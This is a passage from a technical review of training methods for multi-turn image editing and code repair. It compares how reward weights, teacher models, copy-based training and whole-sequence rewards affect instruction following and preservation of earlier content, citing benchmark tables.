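With λ at 0.2, training favours the rewrite, which breaks 2.7 requirements on average to gain 0.95. With λ at 20, it favours doing nothing. It favours the local edit for any λ between 0.6 and 16.

That range is narrower for harder requests. If the best available way to halve an essay succeeds 60% of the time and breaks 20% of what was right, any λ above 3 teaches the model to leave the essay unchanged. A λ that suits date corrections can therefore teach a model to ignore larger requests.

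One way to choose λ is to count every requirement equally. When the user requests one correction, setting λ to the number of requirements already met makes the reward equal the expected change in that number. For this draft λ would be 9, so the reward is 0.35 for the local edit and −1.75 for the rewrite. But once a draft meets more than 16 requirements, the plateau p/b, even the local edit has a negative reward, so a model trained this way would learn to stop editing whether or not the user was satisfied.

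### Rewards for repairing code

Coding research has several versions of this penalty. *CROCODIL* (2026) gives an edited function 0.2 points for building, up to 0.4 for still passing the tests it passed before, and up to 0.4 for passing tests of the new behaviour, which amounts to λ = 1. An unchanged function scores 0.6, one that gains all the new behaviour but fails half of the old tests scores 0.8, and a clean edit scores 1. The destructive edit therefore still scores higher than no edit.

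*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses a stricter reward. Its repair model receives 1 if it fixes the failing test without breaking any test that passed before, and 0 otherwise, so neither destructive edits nor doing nothing is rewarded. However, a repair that breaks one test gets the same reward as one that breaks 40, and successes become rare when there are many tests. A model that fixes the fault 90% of the time and keeps each of 50 tests passing with an independent probability of 0.98 would receive the reward only about a third of the time.

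Other methods penalise the size of an edit. *BoostAPR* (2026) subtracts a capped amount from the reward for large changes. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) penalises only correct repairs, and only once the model solves a problem often enough, so a small wrong edit can't beat a larger correct one. A size penalty gives some protection to behaviour that no test covers, but it would hardly discourage removing the museum's check that rejects half-point ratings, which takes only two lines. *PreciseCoder* warns that such rewards can be hard to optimise and may lower the share of programs that pass their tests.

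These rewards score one edit at a time. The work on training over a whole series of corrections comes mostly from image editing.

### A teacher that receives the original picture

Dorfman and colleagues' training method, ACEdit, trains the editing model on its own outputs. There is no fixed sequence of correct pictures to compare them with, because an edit can have many valid results. If the user asks for a hat and the model adds a different one from the hat in the reference picture, every later picture will also differ from the reference.

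ACEdit therefore uses a second editor, the teacher, to guide the one in training, the student:

1. The student starts from a clean picture, I₀, and carries out ten instructions, c₁ to c₁₀. Each edit starts from its previous output.
2. After each edit, the method adds random noise to the student's picture.
3. The teacher predicts how to remove the noise. It receives the original picture and every instruction so far as one combined request, and its weights never change.
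4. An auxiliary editor makes the same prediction from the same inputs. It trains continually on the student's pictures, so it learns what the student tends to produce.
5. The difference between the two predictions determines how the student's weights change.

In symbols, the gradient for the student's weights θ is:

∇L = w × (v_T − v_A) × ∂x/∂θ

Here x is the student's picture, v_T is the teacher's prediction, v_A is the auxiliary editor's prediction, and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. Both predictions include removing noise, and that part largely cancels out in the subtraction. The remainder points from the pictures the student makes toward the pictures the teacher would produce.

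The ACEdit teacher works from the first poster, where the cello is clean. If it received only the student's last poster, it would keep a smudge on the cello, as an ordinary editor does.

The gradient doesn't pass back through earlier turns. This reduces the compute needed for training, but the student gets no direct signal that a flaw from turn 3 caused a failure at turn 8. Training used 96 synthetic pictures with ten instructions each and took about 4.4 hours on one graphics processor. It adjusted an add-on equal to 0.3% of the model's size.

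On the test of ten local edits described earlier, a vision-language model scored the final pictures from 1 to 5:

| Editor | Consistency with the original | Image quality | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein, before training | 3.03 | 2.73 | 3.31 |
| Same editor, restoring pixels that barely changed | 3.32 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| ACEdit | 3.85 | 3.19 | 3.38 |
| ACEdit, teacher also receives the student's last picture | 2.81 | 2.75 | 3.32 |
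| ACEdit, teacher receives only the last picture and request | 2.28 | 2.71 | 3.23 |
| ACEdit, trained on five edits in a row | 3.29 | 3.23 | 3.25 |

The judge gave the untouched photographs an average quality score of 3.57, so ACEdit avoided more than half of the damage. The gain depended on the teacher's inputs. When the teacher received the student's last picture, the student became less consistent than before training, probably because the teacher reinforced the student's errors. Training didn't make single edits worse, and a separate measure of image quality fell less after one edit by ACEdit than after one by the original model.

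The benefit was much smaller on LME-Bench, where four of the ten edits change the whole picture. ACEdit completed 53 of 100 sessions and the untrained editor completed 49, a difference that could be due to chance. The untrained editor rarely collapsed on this benchmark, which left little to improve, and ACEdit's training covered only local edits.

### Practising on copies

Zhao and colleagues, who built LME-Bench, also train the editor on its own output, but the training pictures are copies, made by having the editor repeatedly follow the instruction "Make everything unchanged". Any difference from the original must therefore be an error. Training then alternates between two tasks. In one, the editor has to reproduce the damaged copy without damaging it further. In the other, it receives the damaged copy and a real request, and learns to match what a teacher model predicts from the clean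 picture and the same request.

The number of copying rounds grows only when the editor's errors stay small, and it usually levels off at about four. An improved student periodically replaces the teacher. This training raised the success rate by turn 10 of LME-Bench from 3% to 44% for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, from 15% to 52% for FireRed-Image-Edit, and from 12% to 38% for FLUX.2-klein-base. At most 4% of sessions collapsed. GPT-Image-2 was still far ahead.

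Removing each task in turn gave these results for the Qwen editor:

| Training | Success by turn 10 | Collapse by turn 10 | Score on single edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 55% | 4.51 |
| Both tasks | 44% | 2% | 4.49 |
| Real requests only | 49% | 6% | 3.88 |
| Copying only | 0% | 80% | 4.33 |

An editor trained only to copy got worse at everything, including preservation, once it had to make real edits. An editor trained without the copying task completed slightly more sessions but tended to change things nobody had mentioned, a pattern that a small λ would also encourage.

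Dorfman and colleagues, who developed ACEdit, tested the FLUX.2 version of this method on their own photographs. It scored 1.29 for consistency, compared with 1.08 for the editor it started from. ACEdit gained far more, but it started from a different version of FLUX.2, and its developers designed the test. When they reran LME-Bench with another judge, the copy-trained editor's success rate by turn 10 was only 10%, so these percentages depend heavily on the judge.

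### Generating the whole sequence at once

Another approach is to train models on good multi-turn examples. Developers usually generate these by having a strong editor make one edit after another, so the examples contain the same drift that the training should prevent.

Chen and colleagues, who built MTEdit-Bench, avoid repeated redrawing by having an image model draw four successive stages of an edit in one pass, as the quarters of one large picture. Software then cuts the picture apart. For eight turns, the last quarter becomes the starting picture for another round. The resulting dataset, MTEdit, has 500,000 sequences averaging 5.4 turns.

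To test the idea, they used Nano Banana 2 to make 10,000 eight-turn sequences in each way, from the same pictures and requests. They trained the same base editor on each set for the same number of steps. These are the scores at turn 8 of MTEdit-Bench, where a failed sequence scores zero afterwards for everything except quality:

| Training data | Instruction following (0–10) | Content consistency (0–10) | Image quality (0–5) |
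|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 | 2.41 | 4.06 |
| 10,000 sequences, one edit after another | 4.26 | 3.84 | 3.96 |
| 10,000 sequences, four stages at once | 5.06 | 4.44 | 4.22 |
| Full MTEdit dataset | 7.45 | 6.42 | 4.33 |

Training on step-by-step examples made the editor better at following requests and keeping content, but image quality ended slightly lower than without any training. The editor seems to have learned some of the decline in quality across its examples. Generating the stages of each example together fixed this. But this change improved consistency less than using multi-turn examples in the first place and adding many more of them. The full run also trained for four times as many steps, so the table doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

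Unlike ACEdit, this training always gives the editor good earlier pictures instead of its own outputs. The method also depends on strong commercial image models, and the quarters sometimes interfere with one another, so a filter has to discard the failures.

### Keeping the original in memory

*AnchorEdit* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts a video model to editing by treating each version of a picture as the next frame. The model always keeps the original picture in memory, along with the four most recent versions. During part of training, the model's own predictions randomly replace some of the correct earlier frames.

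With two recent versions and no original in memory, the model completed 33.5% of sequences longer than eight turns. Adding the original raised this to 40.3%, and keeping four recent versions raised it to 42.7%. The benchmark has only 50 samples, so the number of long sequences must be small. The standard was also lenient, because an edit failed only if it scored below 3 out of 10.

This seems to contradict the ACEdit experiment described earlier, in which giving the student the original picture made it undo earlier edits. The results may differ because AnchorEdit also receives several recent versions. If a stool is blue in the original and yellow in the last four pictures, the model has more evidence that the user wanted yellow. An editor with only one recent picture has to choose between two colours that it has seen once each.

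### Rewarding whole sequences

Reinforcement learning can use a reward that covers several turns. *MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an editor for following three instructions in a row and for preserving what no instruction mentioned. The paper tests several weights for preservation, which play the role of λ. Higher weights made the editor preserve more but follow fewer instructions, and 0.3 gave the best balance.

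That number doesn't carry over to the formula above, because Huang and colleagues first convert each score into how far an attempt is above or below the average for the same task. Otherwise, the score with the larger spread could outweigh the other, much as a large gradient can outweigh a smaller one.

Rewarding the model only when all three edits succeeded taught it little because successes were too rare. At a 60% success rate per edit, 22% of three-edit sequences would succeed, and only 0.6% of ten-edit sequences. Partial credit for each turn worked better. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev completed three edits in a row 22.9% of the time, up from 16.6%, while its already high consistency barely changed.

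*Edit-R2* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for following rules that apply to the whole session, such as a rule that everything the user adds must be purple. Before each edit, the model rewrites the request to include these rules, so "add a lamp" becomes "add a purple lamp". The reward gives equal weight to following the latest instruction, staying consistent with the original, and following the session's rules. If the reward for a turn falls below 0.5, training drops the rest of that attempt, since later edits would build on a bad picture.

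Under these weights, an unchanged picture gets a reward of about 0.33. An edit that satisfies both the request and the rule but scores only 0.5 for consistency gets about 0.83, so the reward can still favour fairly destructive edits. The results fit this. Among third-turn edits in sessions that had succeeded so far, the share that also respected the session's rules rose from 44% to 59%, while consistency fell from 79.9 to 78.5. Removing consistency from the reward led to blurry, noisy pictures.

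Another weak point was the model that judged edits against session rules during training. Its verdicts matched people's only 68% of the time, and it often accepted edits that people rejected. In a test that rewarded only instruction following, training on a single verdict per picture made the editor worse, while training on the average of four verdicts made it better.

### Longer conversations, text and changes of mind

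The length of the training sequences matters. After ten edits, ACEdit trained on five consecutive edits kept only about a third of its gain in consistency. Zhao and colleagues' method held up better beyond its training length, as training on about four rounds of copying still helped at turn ten. Dorfman and colleagues show images from sequences of 15 and 20 steps but scored only ten. Both reinforcement learning studies trained and tested on three turns.

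Dorfman and colleagues suggest that their approach could help in other tasks where a model repeatedly works on its own output. For a report, the teacher would receive the first draft and all the corrections at once. That would help only if the teacher handles the combined request better than the student handles the corrections one by one, and the studies described earlier disagree about whether models do better with combined requests. The method would also need a different way to compare teacher and student, because ACEdit's gradient relies on adding noise to images.

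A teacher anchored to the original protects unstated details only if the original contained them. The cello was in the librarian's first poster, so the teacher would support keeping it. But if a border first appeared in version 3, nothing the teacher receives would include it, so training would not encourage the student to keep it, even if the librarian liked it.

Users also withdraw requirements. Ye and colleagues removed contradictory requests from their data, so if a session's rule was that new objects must be red, no later request was for a blue cup. Training on this data teaches an editor to keep a rule, but includes no examples of dropping one when the user changes their mind.
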